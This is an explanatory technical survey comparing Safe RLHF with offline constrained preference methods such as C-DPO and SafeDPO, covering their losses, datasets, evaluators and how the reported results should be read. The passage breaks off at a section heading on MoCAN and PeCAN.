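# Experiments comparing offline constrained preference training with online Safe RLHF

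## The two ways of training under a safety constraint

Developers usually turn a raw language model into an assistant in two stages. They first train it on example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning, and then adjust it using human judgements about which of two answers is better. Safe RLHF, a method for the second stage, uses separate judgements of helpfulness and harm, and aims to maximize helpfulness while keeping harm under a limit. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. During training, the model writes responses, other networks score them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely. A group at Peking University posted Safe RLHF as a preprint in October 2023 and published it at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024.

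Since 2024, other groups have pursued the same goal offline. They train on a fixed set of labelled responses with a loss derived from direct preference optimization (DPO), without a reinforcement learning loop. The online and offline approaches start from the same kind of data.

### Preference pairs, rewards and costs

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses and a label for the better one. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) collected separate labels for helpfulness and harm. Their crowdworkers checked each response against 14 categories of harm and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked the two responses for helpfulness and, independently, for harmlessness. In the paper's example, a user asks for help in becoming a serial killer, and a detailed plan ranks above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness. Annotators who give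 a single overall label have to weigh the two criteria themselves. Agreement between annotators was 61.65% on overall preference, compared with 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety.

To get from rankings to scores, nearly all work in this area uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives each response a score and makes the probability of winning depend on the difference between the scores:

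$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Dai and colleagues made the reward model by replacing the last layer of a language model with one that outputs a single number. They trained it to make the annotators' helpfulness rankings as probable as possible, which means minimizing $-\log\sigma(R(x,y_w)-R(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the response ranked more helpful and $y_l$ is the other. The $\sigma$ term is the modeled probability that annotators prefer $y_w$, so equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of 2 means a response is preferred about 88% of the time.

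Only differences enter this loss. Adding 100 to every score would leave it unchanged, so a reward of zero has no particular meaning. That does no damage to a ranking, but a safety limit needs a fixed point on the scale. The cost model therefore has a loss in two parts. For one pair, with $y_w$ now the *more harmful* response and $s$ equal to +1 for a response marked harmful and −1 for one marked harmless, it is

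$$-\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_w)-C(x,y_l)\big)\;-\;\log\sigma\big(s_w\,C(x,y_w)\big)\;-\;\log\sigma\big(s_l\,C(x,y_l)\big)$$

The first term is the usual ranking loss. The other two push the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless ones below it. Dai and colleagues show that these terms still fit the Bradley-Terry scheme if one imagines a virtual response with a cost of zero, on the border between safe and unsafe, and compares every real response with it. A version trained on rankings alone ordered 69.5% of test pairs correctly but matched only 55.4% of the safety labels, little better than chance. The first-round cost model, trained with all three terms, matched 95.62%.

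### From every response to the average response

With the two models in hand, the natural goal is to maximize reward and permit nothing with a positive cost:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\,[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x,y) \le 0 \;\text{ for every prompt } x \text{ and every response } y \sim \pi_\theta$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, meaning the language model being trained. The constraint is a hard one, which Dai and colleagues wrote down but set aside because reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee that every possible response is safe. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) gives the same reason. A language model also assigns at least a tiny probability to almost any string of words, so training can approach the hard constraint but never strictly meet it.

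Safe RLHF replaces the rule with a limit on expected cost:

$$\max_\theta\; J_R(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\,[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\,[C(x,y)]+d \le 0$$

The average cost must stay at or below −d, a threshold that the developer chooses. Dai and colleagues set it to 0 in their first round of training and to −3 in the next two.

A model can satisfy a limit on average cost while still giving some unsafe responses, because very safe responses offset them. Suppose a model gives three firm refusals with a cost of −10 each and one set of dangerous instructions with a cost of +6. Its average cost is −6, comfortably inside even the stricter threshold, yet one response in four is unsafe. Lowering the threshold d allows less of this offsetting but doesn't prevent it, so d controls the frequency of harmful responses only indirectly. In *SafeDPO*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026)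 make this objection to most earlier work, both online and offline, and argue that even small violations can carry serious risk in critical applications. The formula does permit unsafe responses, but how often trained models produce them is an empirical question.

### One step of PPO-Lagrangian

Safe RLHF handles the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, written λ, which sets a price on cost. The constrained problem becomes

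$$\min_\theta\,\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\big[-J_R(\theta)+\lambda\,J_C(\theta)\big]$$

and training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting the price. The policy updates use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps each change to the policy small. The name PPO-Lagrangian comes from the older field of safe reinforcement learning: in OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for a library of such algorithms, "PPO-lag" is simply PPO with the Lagrangian steps added.

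Each step begins with the policy sampling responses to a batch of prompts, two per prompt in Dai and colleagues' runs. The reward model and the cost model each give every finished response one score, which the algorithm assigns to the response's last token. Every token also receives a penalty proportional to $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the log of the ratio of the token's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. Averaged over responses, this log ratio is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. A coefficient β sets the penalty's weight. Without such a penalty, training for high scores could move the policy far from ordinary language.

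PPO does not use the raw scores. Two further networks, the critics, predict how much reward and how much cost a partly written response will go on to collect. The difference between outcome and prediction is the advantage, and a token with a positive reward advantage led to something better than expected. The policy update then follows the combination

$$\frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,\big(\hat A^{\,r}-\lambda\,\hat A^{\,c}\big)$$

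where $\hat A^{\,r}$ and $\hat A^{\,c}$ are the reward and cost advantages. PPO ignores any further gain from moving a token's probability more than 10% in the favoured direction within one update. Alongside this, Dai and colleagues kept training the policy on the original fine-tuning examples.

Dividing by 1 + λ gives reward and cost equal weight at λ = 1, while at λ = 3 reward carries a quarter of the weight and cost three quarters. The published version of *Safe RLHF* puts the full KL penalty into both the reward and the cost channel, so after the division the pull toward the reference model has weight β at any λ. The 2023 preprint puts half the penalty in each channel, which reduces that weight to β/2. Two groups that reimplement Safe RLHF with identical settings, one from each text, would therefore train with KL penalties of different strengths.

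Last comes the multiplier. In OmniSafe's generic version, λ rises by an amount proportional to the excess of cost over the limit, falls when cost is under the limit, and stops at zero. Dai and colleagues update its logarithm instead:

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C(\theta_k)$$

Safe RLHF estimates $J_C$ from a moving average of recent cost scores. For example, if λ is 1 under its later settings (a threshold of −3 and α = 0.04), an average cost of −1 exceeds the threshold by 2 and raises λ to about 1.08. An average of −5 lowers λ to about 0.92, which gives helpfulness somewhat more weight.

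The loop keeps six networks in play.

| Network | Task in the loop | Does training change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy (or actor) | Generates the responses | Yes |
| Reference model | Supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty | No |
| Reward model | Scores helpfulness | No |
| Reward critic | Predicts the reward still to come | Yes |
| Cost model | Scores harm | No |
| Cost critic | Predicts the cost still to come | Yes |

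*Efficient RLHF* (2023) lists four networks as the minimum for ordinary RLHF with PPO: policy, reference model, reward model and critic. Safe RLHF adds a cost model and a second critic, bringing the minimum to six. Dai and colleagues never count the critics explicitly, but their separate advantage estimates for reward and cost require both. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), which uses most of the same method but replaces the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty, fits a critic baseline for reward and another for cost. Other papers give smaller numbers because they count different things. For instance, *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* refers to the three models that Safe RLHF has to train: the reward model, the cost model and the policy.

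### Three rounds from Alpaca to Beaver

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, their reproduction of an existing seven-billion-parameter model fine-tuned from Meta's LLaMA on instructions. It suited them because it gave roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. They then ran the pipeline three times. In each round, the current model generated three to six responses per prompt, crowdworkers labelled the resulting pairs, the team trained new reward and cost models on those labels, and PPO-Lagrangian produced the next model. They named the results Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. Each round's starting model also served as its reference model, so the penalty for drifting from the reference was measured against a newer model each time.

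The first round used prompts from public safety datasets. Before the second and third rounds, the researchers red-teamed the latest model by hand, looking for prompts that still drew harmful answers, and added those prompts to the training set. For example, Beaver-v1 would decline to name an ideal murder weapon but then describe several.

Crowdworkers flagged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses on the evaluation prompts as harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. In head-to-head comparisons by human raters, Beaver-v3 gained 363.86 Elo points over Alpaca-7B on helpfulness and 237.98 on harmlessness. On the conventional Elo scale, those leads correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gain was larger on harmlessness (268.31) than on helpfulness (244.91).

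Offline methods later tried to match this result. It is strong evidence that the pipeline as a whole works, but weaker evidence about any one part, because getting from Alpaca-7B to Beaver-v3 took three rounds of fresh human labels on the model's own latest responses, two rounds of red teaming, three generations of scoring models and the constrained optimization itself. The paper's baselines, including runs with fixed weights on reward and cost, all used reinforcement learning. Dai and colleagues tested no offline method, but they listed offline algorithms among the directions for future work.

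### DPO, and why it needs no generation

DPO starts from the same KL-regularized goal as ordinary RLHF, with no safety limit: maximize expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, build on the fact that this problem has an exact solution,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

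The best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with reward. The term $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they sum to one. Computing it would mean adding up over every possible response, which is hopeless, and this is why the formula alone does not yield a training method. But it can be turned round to express the reward through the policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

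The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses. It cancels. Substituting the policy in training for the optimal one leaves the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,m(y_w)-m(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad m(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $m(y)$, the log ratio, is the amount by which training has raised a response's log-probability above its value under the reference model.

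The loss is computed from the probabilities of responses already in the dataset. Each training step computes the probability of the two stored responses under both the policy and the frozen reference model, then updates the policy to favor the preferred response. If β is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response by 2 and lowered that of the rejected response by 3, the implied reward gap is 0.5 and the implied probability that the preferred response wins is 62%. Training doesn't generate or score responses or use a critic, so it needs only two of the six networks in the table, the policy and the reference model.

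### What the pairs leave open

DPO needs one preferred response per pair, but the safety data rank each pair separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the two rankings can disagree. Training only on helpfulness teaches the model to comply with harmful requests, such as writing a plan for a serial killer, while training only on harmlessness ignores how useful an answer is. The constrained objective requires combining the two rankings, but the labels don't determine how much weight each should get.

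If, to use invented numbers, the detailed plan in the example had a reward of 4 and a cost of 5, and the refusal had a reward of 1 and a cost of −5, then reward minus λ times cost would be 4 − 5λ for the plan and 1 + 5λ for the refusal. The plan should be preferred when λ is below 0.3, and the refusal when it is above. The annotators' rankings are the same in either case because they record only the order of the responses, not the size of the differences between them. Safe RLHF gets those differences from its scoring models and finds λ during training, based on what the current policy generates. An offline constrained method must get the differences and λ another way or work without them.

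One family of methods keeps the scoring models and drops the reinforcement learning. In Constrained DPO, or C-DPO, Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, take a reward model and a cost model trained beforehand, compute $r-\lambda c$ for the stored responses and draw new preference labels from the Bradley-Terry model on that combined score. Ordinary DPO on the relabelled pairs then aims at the policy

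$$\pi^*_\lambda(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda\,c(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The C-DPO paper proves that training reaches the target policy if the new dataset is large enough and fits the combined preferences perfectly, which real datasets do only approximately. To choose λ, C-DPO compares the trained policy's expected cost with the limit, adjusts λ, relabels the data and trains again. The expected cost is an average over the policy's own responses, so choosing λ can still require generating responses, even though computing the DPO loss does not. Safe RLHF also divides its update by 1 + λ, while C-DPO does not. At λ = 1, Safe RLHF's update therefore corresponds to a β twice as large in C-DPO, so the same values of λ and β do not give the same trade-off in both methods.

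The other family works from the labels directly. SafeDPO is its plainest example, and it returns to the hard constraint that Safe RLHF gave up. Kim and colleagues define a modified reward equal to the ordinary one for safe responses and to minus infinity for unsafe ones. Put into the exact solution above, minus infinity makes the multiplying factor zero, so the optimal policy never produces an unsafe response. It also makes the cost model unnecessary, because the size of a cost no longer matters, only whether the response is safe, and the annotators have already recorded that. The method edits the helpfulness pairs accordingly:

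- if the more helpful response is safe, the pair stays as it is;
- if the more helpful response is unsafe and the other is safe, the two swap places;
- if both are unsafe, the pair goes.

The method then runs DPO on the edited pairs, with an optional margin that widens the gap between safe and unsafe responses. It has no λ because it fixes the trade-off between helpfulness and safety in advance, ranking any safe response above any unsafe one, no matter how unhelpful the safe response is or how mild the harm in the unsafe one. This ranking is plainly right in the serial killer example, but when annotators would disagree about whether a response is safe, it turns a doubtful label into an absolute preference.

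Kim and colleagues prove that their loss has the same optimum as the hard-constrained problem, provided the reference model gives safe responses at least some minimum probability on every prompt. They consider this a mild assumption, since a refusal is always available. The proof concerns the ideal policy, so a network trained for a limited time on about 27,000 labelled pairs can still produce unsafe responses.

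## How the comparisons are scored

Researchers measure how often a trained model gives unsafe responses by sending it test prompts, having another model or human raters score the responses, and averaging the scores. Studies do these steps differently, so harmless ratios of 90% in one paper and 95% in another don't by themselves show which method is safer.

### The test prompts

The main prompt collections come from the Peking University group that developed Safe RLHF. One is PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, with about 27,000 entries for training and 3,000 for testing. Each entry contains a prompt, two responses, and labels showing which response is more helpful, which is safer, and whether each one is safe. Kim and colleagues trained SafeDPO on this dataset and generated one response per prompt in the test split. The counts in their safety comparison add up to 798 prompts. Kim and colleagues don't explain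 why this is so far below 3,000, though a dataset of response pairs can repeat prompts.

BeaverTails has the same kinds of labels. Liu and colleagues trained C-DPO on 15,000 of its training entries, then generated five responses to each of 2,000 prompts drawn at random from its test split.

For *Safe RLHF*, Dai and colleagues built their own evaluation set because they knew of none that covered both helpfulness and harmlessness. It combines prompts written for the 14 harm categories, prompts from public datasets that the team had kept out of training, and a tenth of the prompts from each round of red teaming. The researchers wrote the red-team prompts while attacking Beaver-v1 and Beaver-v2, so the set is biased against those two models. An offline method compared with Beaver-v1 on this set would therefore have an advantage.

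All of these collections are heavily weighted towards risky requests, so their helpfulness scores mostly measure how a model handles questions about crime, self-harm or discrimination. They are weak evidence of how well it summarizes a report. Measuring over-refusal requires harmless prompts that look dangerous, so Kim and colleagues used XSTest, a benchmark with 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts.

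The number of responses matters too, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a certain prompt one time in five. A single random sample has a 20% chance of being harmful, and five samples have a 67% chance of including at least one harmful answer. Dai and colleagues' model-based evaluation used greedy search, which picks the most likely token at every step and always gives the same answer, so it would probably miss the problem. Sampling one random response per prompt still gives a fair estimate of the harmless ratio over many prompts, but greedy search can miss failures that are rare on any one prompt.

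### Scoring models, judges and people

Of the evaluators, reward and cost models need the fewest resources. To score every Beaver model on the same scale, Dai and colleagues trained a pair called the unified reward and cost models on an even mix of labels from all three rounds of Safe RLHF. Kim and colleagues use this pair for their main results. Liu and colleagues also follow the model-based procedure from the Safe RLHF paper.

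A judge such as GPT-4 scores responses by following written instructions. In Dai and colleagues' evaluation, GPT-4 read two responses to the same prompt and scored both, and the team converted the resulting wins and losses into Elo ratings. Kim and colleagues adapted the instructions from that evaluation to show GPT-4 one response at a time. It rated helpfulness from 1 to 10 and harmlessness from 0 to 10. They counted a response as safe if its harmlessness score was above 5.

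The harmlessness instructions in both papers list the 14 harm categories and then add that a response which avoids these harms should try to offer more helpful information. A judge that follows this wording will give a safe and useful answer a higher harmlessness score than a bare refusal. The harmlessness and helpfulness scores therefore overlap by design, at least at the top of the scale.

Human ratings also depend on the instructions raters receive. In a smaller test, Kim and colleagues asked five annotators to label two responses from each model to the last 100 test questions. In one of their examples, a user wants to abuse a pet without anyone noticing. The researchers told annotators to mark a response with practical tips as helpful but harmful, and a response that suggests healthier ways to handle frustration as harmless but unhelpful. They say that the dataset's labels often treat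 the second kind of response as both safe and helpful. The helpfulness ratings of a reward model trained on those labels would therefore differ from those of a person following the researchers' instructions, even if neither made a mistake.

### Two measures of harm

In Safe RLHF and C-DPO, a cost above zero means that a response is unsafe, so lower numbers are better. Kim and colleagues reverse the sign and report average negative cost as "harmlessness", so higher numbers are better. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran and colleagues, 2024) presents SACPO, an offline method that usually trains a model for helpfulness and then for safety. SACPO replaces the cost with a safety function whose average must stay at or above a threshold. A cost of −3, a harmlessness score of 3 and a safety value of 3 can all describe the same response.

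Even when the signs match, the sizes of the costs may not be comparable. Liu and colleagues' supervised fine-tuned model has an average cost of 10.63, and Kim and colleagues' has an average cost of 0.77. The two studies use different models and prompts, so the difference in cost is not evidence that Liu and colleagues started from a model fourteen times as harmful.

The harmless ratio is the share of responses with a cost at or below zero, regardless of how far each cost is from zero. Average harmlessness takes that distance into account, so the two measures can rank models differently. Suppose one model gives nine responses with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of +1. Its harmless ratio is 90% and its average harmlessness is 1.7. If a second model gives eight responses with a cost of −8 and two with a cost of +4, its ratio is only 80% but its average is 5.6. The second model gives twice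 as many unsafe responses, and worse ones, but has a higher average because its safe responses have much lower costs.

Harmless ratio and average harmlessness can rank the same two methods differently. With the unified cost model as evaluator, Kim and colleagues report a harmless ratio of 88.97% for Safe RLHF and 85.46% for P-SACPO, a variant of SACPO that merges models to balance helpfulness and harmlessness. P-SACPO has the higher average harmlessness, at 4.16 compared with 3.63 for Safe RLHF.

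The choice of measure can also favor the method whose training goal it matches. An expected-cost constraint limits the average cost, whereas SafeDPO learns from safe and unsafe labels, which the harmless ratio counts. The ratio is more direct for a developer who wants to know how often a model will do harm, since lowering the cost of a polite refusal from −5 to −10 improves the average without making anyone safer. But the ratio counts a mild insult the same as a bomb recipe. The average cost of the unsafe responses alone would show how bad they are, but neither Kim and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report it in their main results.

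### The helpfulness scale

Reward has no natural zero, so Kim and colleagues rescale it using two of their own models. They set the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model, which has a raw average reward of −1.48, to 0. They set DPO-HELPFUL, an ordinary DPO model trained only on the helpfulness labels, to 10. Its raw average is 4.27, which makes the distance between the two models 5.75. For a model with raw reward $R$, the normalized score is

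$$H = 10\times\frac{R-(-1.48)}{4.27-(-1.48)} = 10\times\frac{R+1.48}{5.75}$$

The raw rewards are rescaled by adding 1.48, dividing by 5.75 and multiplying by 10. This changes Safe RLHF's reward from 0.95 to 4.23 and SafeDPO's from 1.17 to 4.61.

Normalizing the rewards moves the zero point, which is harmless, but it also stretches the scale, which makes gaps look bigger. SafeDPO leads Safe RLHF by 0.38 on the normalized scale and by 0.22 in raw reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a raw gap of 0.22 between two responses means people would prefer the higher-scoring one about 55% of the time. Readers have to convert the normalized scores back to raw reward to see that this advantage is small.

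The top of the scale is also an odd target, because the unified cost model classifies only 37.59% of DPO-HELPFUL's responses as safe. Its score of 10 probably comes partly from answering requests that a safe model should refuse. The scale therefore doesn't show whether a constrained method that scores 4.6 is close to the best that any safe model could do or far below it.

Every score also depends on how the two anchor models performed. If DPO-HELPFUL had reached a raw reward of 5.27, Safe RLHF's normalized score would have dropped from 4.23 to 3.60, even with the same responses. Kim and colleagues use a different scale in another table, where the first-round Beaver models do the scoring. In that table, the lowest-scoring model gets 0 and the highest gets 10, so a 10 refers to a different model in each table.

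Some figures in the paper also differ between tables that use the same evaluator and settings. The main 7B SafeDPO model scores 4.61 for helpfulness in one table and 4.86 in another. DPO-HARMLESS, trained only on the harmlessness labels, scores 0.52 and 1.04. Kim and colleagues don't say whether they retrained the models or only generated new responses. SafeDPO's lead over Safe RLHF is 0.38, which falls between these two differences of 0.25 and 0.52.

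### How accurate the unified models are

Dai and colleagues tested the unified reward and cost models on labelled response pairs drawn equally from the three rounds. The reward model gave a higher score to the response that crowdworkers had ranked more helpful in 73.95% of pairs. The cost model identified the more harmful response in 70.44% of pairs and matched the safe or unsafe label for 85.83% of responses.

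The ranking figures are better than they appear because the annotators agreed with each other on only about two comparisons in three, and no model can match such noisy labels every time. Still, the reward model ranks about one pair in four differently from the crowdworkers, so its ranking of a single pair is weak evidence.

Averaging over hundreds of prompts removes much of the random error, but not all of it. For a harmless ratio near 89% measured on 798 prompts, random variation in the prompts and responses leaves a margin of error of about two percentage points either way. Kim and colleagues report ratios of 89.60% for SACPO and 88.97% for Safe RLHF, or 715 and 710 safe responses. That difference is too small to rank the two methods.

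Averaging doesn't remove mistakes that the cost model makes consistently. If it were wrong about 14.17% of the 798 responses, it would misjudge about 113 of them. How much this matters depends on where the mistakes fall. Suppose the cost model were equally likely to misjudge a safe response and an unsafe one, whichever method produced it. For a true harmless ratio $p$, the measured ratio would then be

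$$0.8583\,p + 0.1417\,(1-p)$$

Two methods with true ratios of 95% and 85% would score about 82% and 75%. The gap would shrink from ten points to about seven, but the order would stay the same.

The cost model's mistakes can't be spread this evenly, because under this formula a perfectly safe model would score only 85.83%, and Kim and colleagues report 96.87% for SafeDPO. The cost model must either make fewer mistakes on SafeDPO's responses than on Dai and colleagues' test pairs, or tend to label unsafe responses as safe, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show which. The first explanation is plausible, since a clear refusal is easier to classify than a partly harmful answer. But if the cost model recognizes one method's refusals more reliably than another's because of their style, it could produce a gap of several points between equally safe methods, and testing on more prompts would make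 that false gap look more certain.

Dai and colleagues measured the accuracy on data from their own pipeline, and it may differ for responses from models that other groups trained offline. A difference of two or three points in harmless ratio, or a few tenths in normalized helpfulness, therefore needs support from another evaluator before it counts as a real difference between methods.

### Which version of Safe RLHF is the baseline

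Researchers can compare an offline method with Safe RLHF by testing it against one of the Beaver models or by running the online training themselves. Liu and colleagues compared C-DPO with Beaver-v1. This avoided running reinforcement learning and provided a baseline tuned by the people who designed Safe RLHF. But C-DPO started from Llama-2-7B, while Beaver-v1 is derived from the older LLaMA. Dai and colleagues suggested in the Safe RLHF paper that moving to Llama 2 could improve performance, so some of C-DPO's advantage in reward could come from the newer base model.

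The models were also trained on different data. C-DPO was trained on BeaverTails and tested on prompts from the same dataset, whereas Beaver-v1 was trained on the prompts and labels from the first round of the Safe RLHF pipeline. The comparison therefore shows how the two finished models perform, but not how much of the difference is due to replacing reinforcement learning with DPO.

Kim and colleagues removed these two confounds by rerunning Safe RLHF. They fine-tuned a Llama 2 version of Alpaca-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K and used it as the starting point for SafeDPO, their ordinary DPO models and Safe RLHF, then trained all of them on the same dataset. This design is better for comparing algorithms, but it doesn't cover SACPO and P-SACPO. For those, the team used released models, which Wachi and colleagues had trained from Alpaca-7B without the shared fine-tuning step.

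Rerunning a baseline brings a different risk, that it may be poorly tuned. Kim and colleagues used the official Safe RLHF code and the published settings, except for a batch size of 8 to avoid running out of memory. Those settings come in three versions, one for each round, and the SafeDPO paper doesn't specify which one the rerun used. The Safe RLHF team had also chosen them for a different starting model. Kim and colleagues report SafeDPO results at several safety margins and use a margin of 10 in the comparisons, but they report no similar search for Safe RLHF.

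The choice of checkpoint could matter as much as the settings, because reinforcement learning can keep raising reward model scores after the responses have stopped improving. To avoid this, Dai and colleagues evaluated several checkpoints from each training run, using a small human evaluation and a unified scoring model to choose one that had trained enough but not too much. A Beaver model therefore has a slight advantage when the unified models act as evaluators, because the team had already used that kind of score to select it. A rerun without this selection step might stop too late and make Safe RLHF look worse than it is.

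Both kinds of baseline also stop after one round of Safe RLHF. In the first of the full three rounds, both responses were unsafe in about 44% of the labelled pairs. By the third, that share had fallen to about 6%, and most pairs contained two safe responses. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues use Beaver-v3, the model from the third round, as a baseline. Their experiments can test whether an offline method matches one round of Safe RLHF, but not whether it matches the three rounds that produced the best published Beaver results. A fair comparison with all three rounds would also give the offline method new labels after each round, so it would no longer train on a fixed dataset.

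The table lists the evaluation protocols, with Dai and colleagues' original experiment first for reference.

| Study | Base model | Online baseline | Prompts and responses | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | Alpaca-7B, built on LLaMA | Beaver-v1, v2 and v3, with no offline method for comparison | Own three-part evaluation set; greedy responses for the scoring models | Unified reward and cost models; GPT-4; human raters |
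| Liu and colleagues | Llama-2-7B for C-DPO; Alpaca-7B for the baseline | Beaver-v1 | 2,000 BeaverTails test prompts, five responses each | Reward and cost models |
| Kim and colleagues, main test | Alpaca-7B, built on Llama 2 and fine-tuned on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K | Safe RLHF, rerun for one round from the same model | 798 PKU-SafeRLHF-30K test prompts, one response each | Unified reward and cost models; GPT-4 |
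| Kim and colleagues, human test | Same as main test | Same rerun | Last 100 test questions, two responses each | Five annotators |
| Kim and colleagues, over-refusal test | Same as main test | Same rerun | XSTest: 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts | GPT-5.1 |

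## Results for offline methods that use reward and cost models

C-DPO (2024) appears to be the first offline constrained method tested against a Safe RLHF model. Later methods changed how λ is chosen or where the scores come from.

### C-DPO against Beaver-v1

Liu and colleagues scored both stored responses to every training prompt once and reused those scores throughout. In each iteration, they relabelled the pairs by reward minus λ times cost and ran DPO. The resulting model then answered 1,000 training prompts four times each, and they changed λ by 0.04 times the gap between the average cost of those answers and the cost limit of 0, so an average cost of 5 would raise λ by 0.2. λ started at 0.5 and settled at about 0.4. They kept the model with the highest average reward among those that met the limit.

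The proof that C-DPO reaches its target policy assumes that preference labels are drawn at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities. A response that scores 0.1 higher than the other should win about 52% of the time, and one that scores 3 higher about 95%. To save computation, Liu and colleagues relabelled the data by always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. Both gaps then produce the same label, so DPO can't learn how large they were, and the proof doesn't cover the method as they ran it.

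The test used five responses to each of 2,000 BeaverTails prompts. Lower cost is better, and the ± figures give the spread across responses.

| Model | Starting point | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Llama-2-7B | 1.78 ± 7.07 | 10.63 ± 19.72 |
| DPO, helpfulness only | SFT | 6.16 ± 6.15 | 12.45 ± 18.63 |
| Beaver-v1 | Alpaca-7B | 0.39 ± 6.01 | −11.64 ± 10.14 |
| C-DPO, λ = 1 | SFT | 2.90 ± 5.79 | −9.47 ± 12.41 |
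| C-DPO, λ = 0.4 | SFT | 4.26 ± 5.59 | −0.58 ± 16.70 |

Neither C-DPO model beats Beaver-v1 on both reward and cost. C-DPO's reward is 2.51 higher at λ = 1 and 3.87 higher at λ = 0.4, but its cost is also higher, by 2.17 and 11.06 respectively. Liu and colleagues describe this as significantly higher reward under the same safety constraint, which is true in the sense that all three models have an average cost below 0. But Beaver-v1's average cost is more than 11 points below that limit, while C-DPO's at λ = 0.4 is just below it, and a looser limit on harm usually allows higher reward. The λ = 1 model is closer to Beaver-v1 in cost, which makes it the better match for comparison.

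C-DPO started from Llama 2, a newer base model than Beaver-v1's. Liu and colleagues' SFT model already had a higher reward than Beaver-v1 before any preference training, and C-DPO at λ = 1 added only 1.12 in reward while cutting cost by 20.10. Liu and colleagues didn't score Alpaca-7B, Beaver-v1's starting model, so the equivalent gain for Beaver-v1 is unknown, and much of C-DPO's 2.51-point lead in reward could come from the base model. They also fine-tuned their SFT model on what they call the entire BeaverTails dataset, without saying whether they left out the test split. If they didn't leave it out, C-DPO had an additional advantage on the test prompts.

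According to the appendix, the scoring models were the publicly released version 1.0 reward and cost models from the Peking University group. These models both labelled C-DPO's training data and scored its test responses. Liu and colleagues say that earlier work, including Safe RLHF, also used them. This makes the comparison fairer, since both methods were trained towards the scores later used to evaluate them, but it also means that the table contains no independent check. If C-DPO learned to write harmful answers that this cost model scores as safe, the table would show this as an improvement in safety.

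### How many unsafe responses an average can hide

An average cost of −0.58 satisfies the limit, but the spread around it is large. Liu and colleagues call the ± figures variances, but they are probably standard deviations, which is what a ± sign usually introduces. The SFT model has an average cost of 10.63 ± 19.72. If 19.72 were a variance, the standard deviation would be 4.44, and about 99% of the model's responses would be unsafe, assuming a roughly normal distribution. Reading 19.72 as a standard deviation gives about 71% unsafe, which is much more consistent with Liu and colleagues choosing the model partly because it produces both harmful and harmless responses.

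On that reading, the share of unsafe responses is the part of a normal curve that lies above zero:

$$P(C>0)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\text{average cost}}{\text{standard deviation}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For C-DPO at λ = 0.4, the ratio is −0.58/16.70, or −0.03, and the unsafe share is about 49%. The share is about 22% at λ = 1 and about 13% for Beaver-v1. The model that Liu and colleagues selected as optimal would therefore give an unsafe answer almost half the time on prompts that are mostly risky. Many of those answers would be clearly unsafe, since under the same assumption the unsafe responses would have an average cost of about 13 at λ = 0.4, compared with 5 for Beaver-v1.

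These estimates are rough because costs could easily form two clumps, one of refusals and one of harmful answers, and a few responses with extremely high costs could produce the same average with a smaller unsafe share. Still, Liu and colleagues observe in their plots that the λ = 0.4 model gives more harmful responses than the λ = 1 model. The algorithm satisfied the expected-cost constraint, but a developer who wanted no more than 5% unsafe responses would need a much stricter limit. With the λ = 1 model's spread, the average cost would have to fall to about −20.

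The sample answers in the appendix show that Beaver-v1 can also fail badly despite a low average. Asked for steps to smuggle goods across a border, Beaver-v1 and C-DPO at λ = 0.4 both gave advice on transporting and hiding the goods, while C-DPO at λ = 1 described licences and customs clearance instead. These are a few selected examples, so they don't show which model fails more often.

### MoCAN and PeCAN choose λ before training

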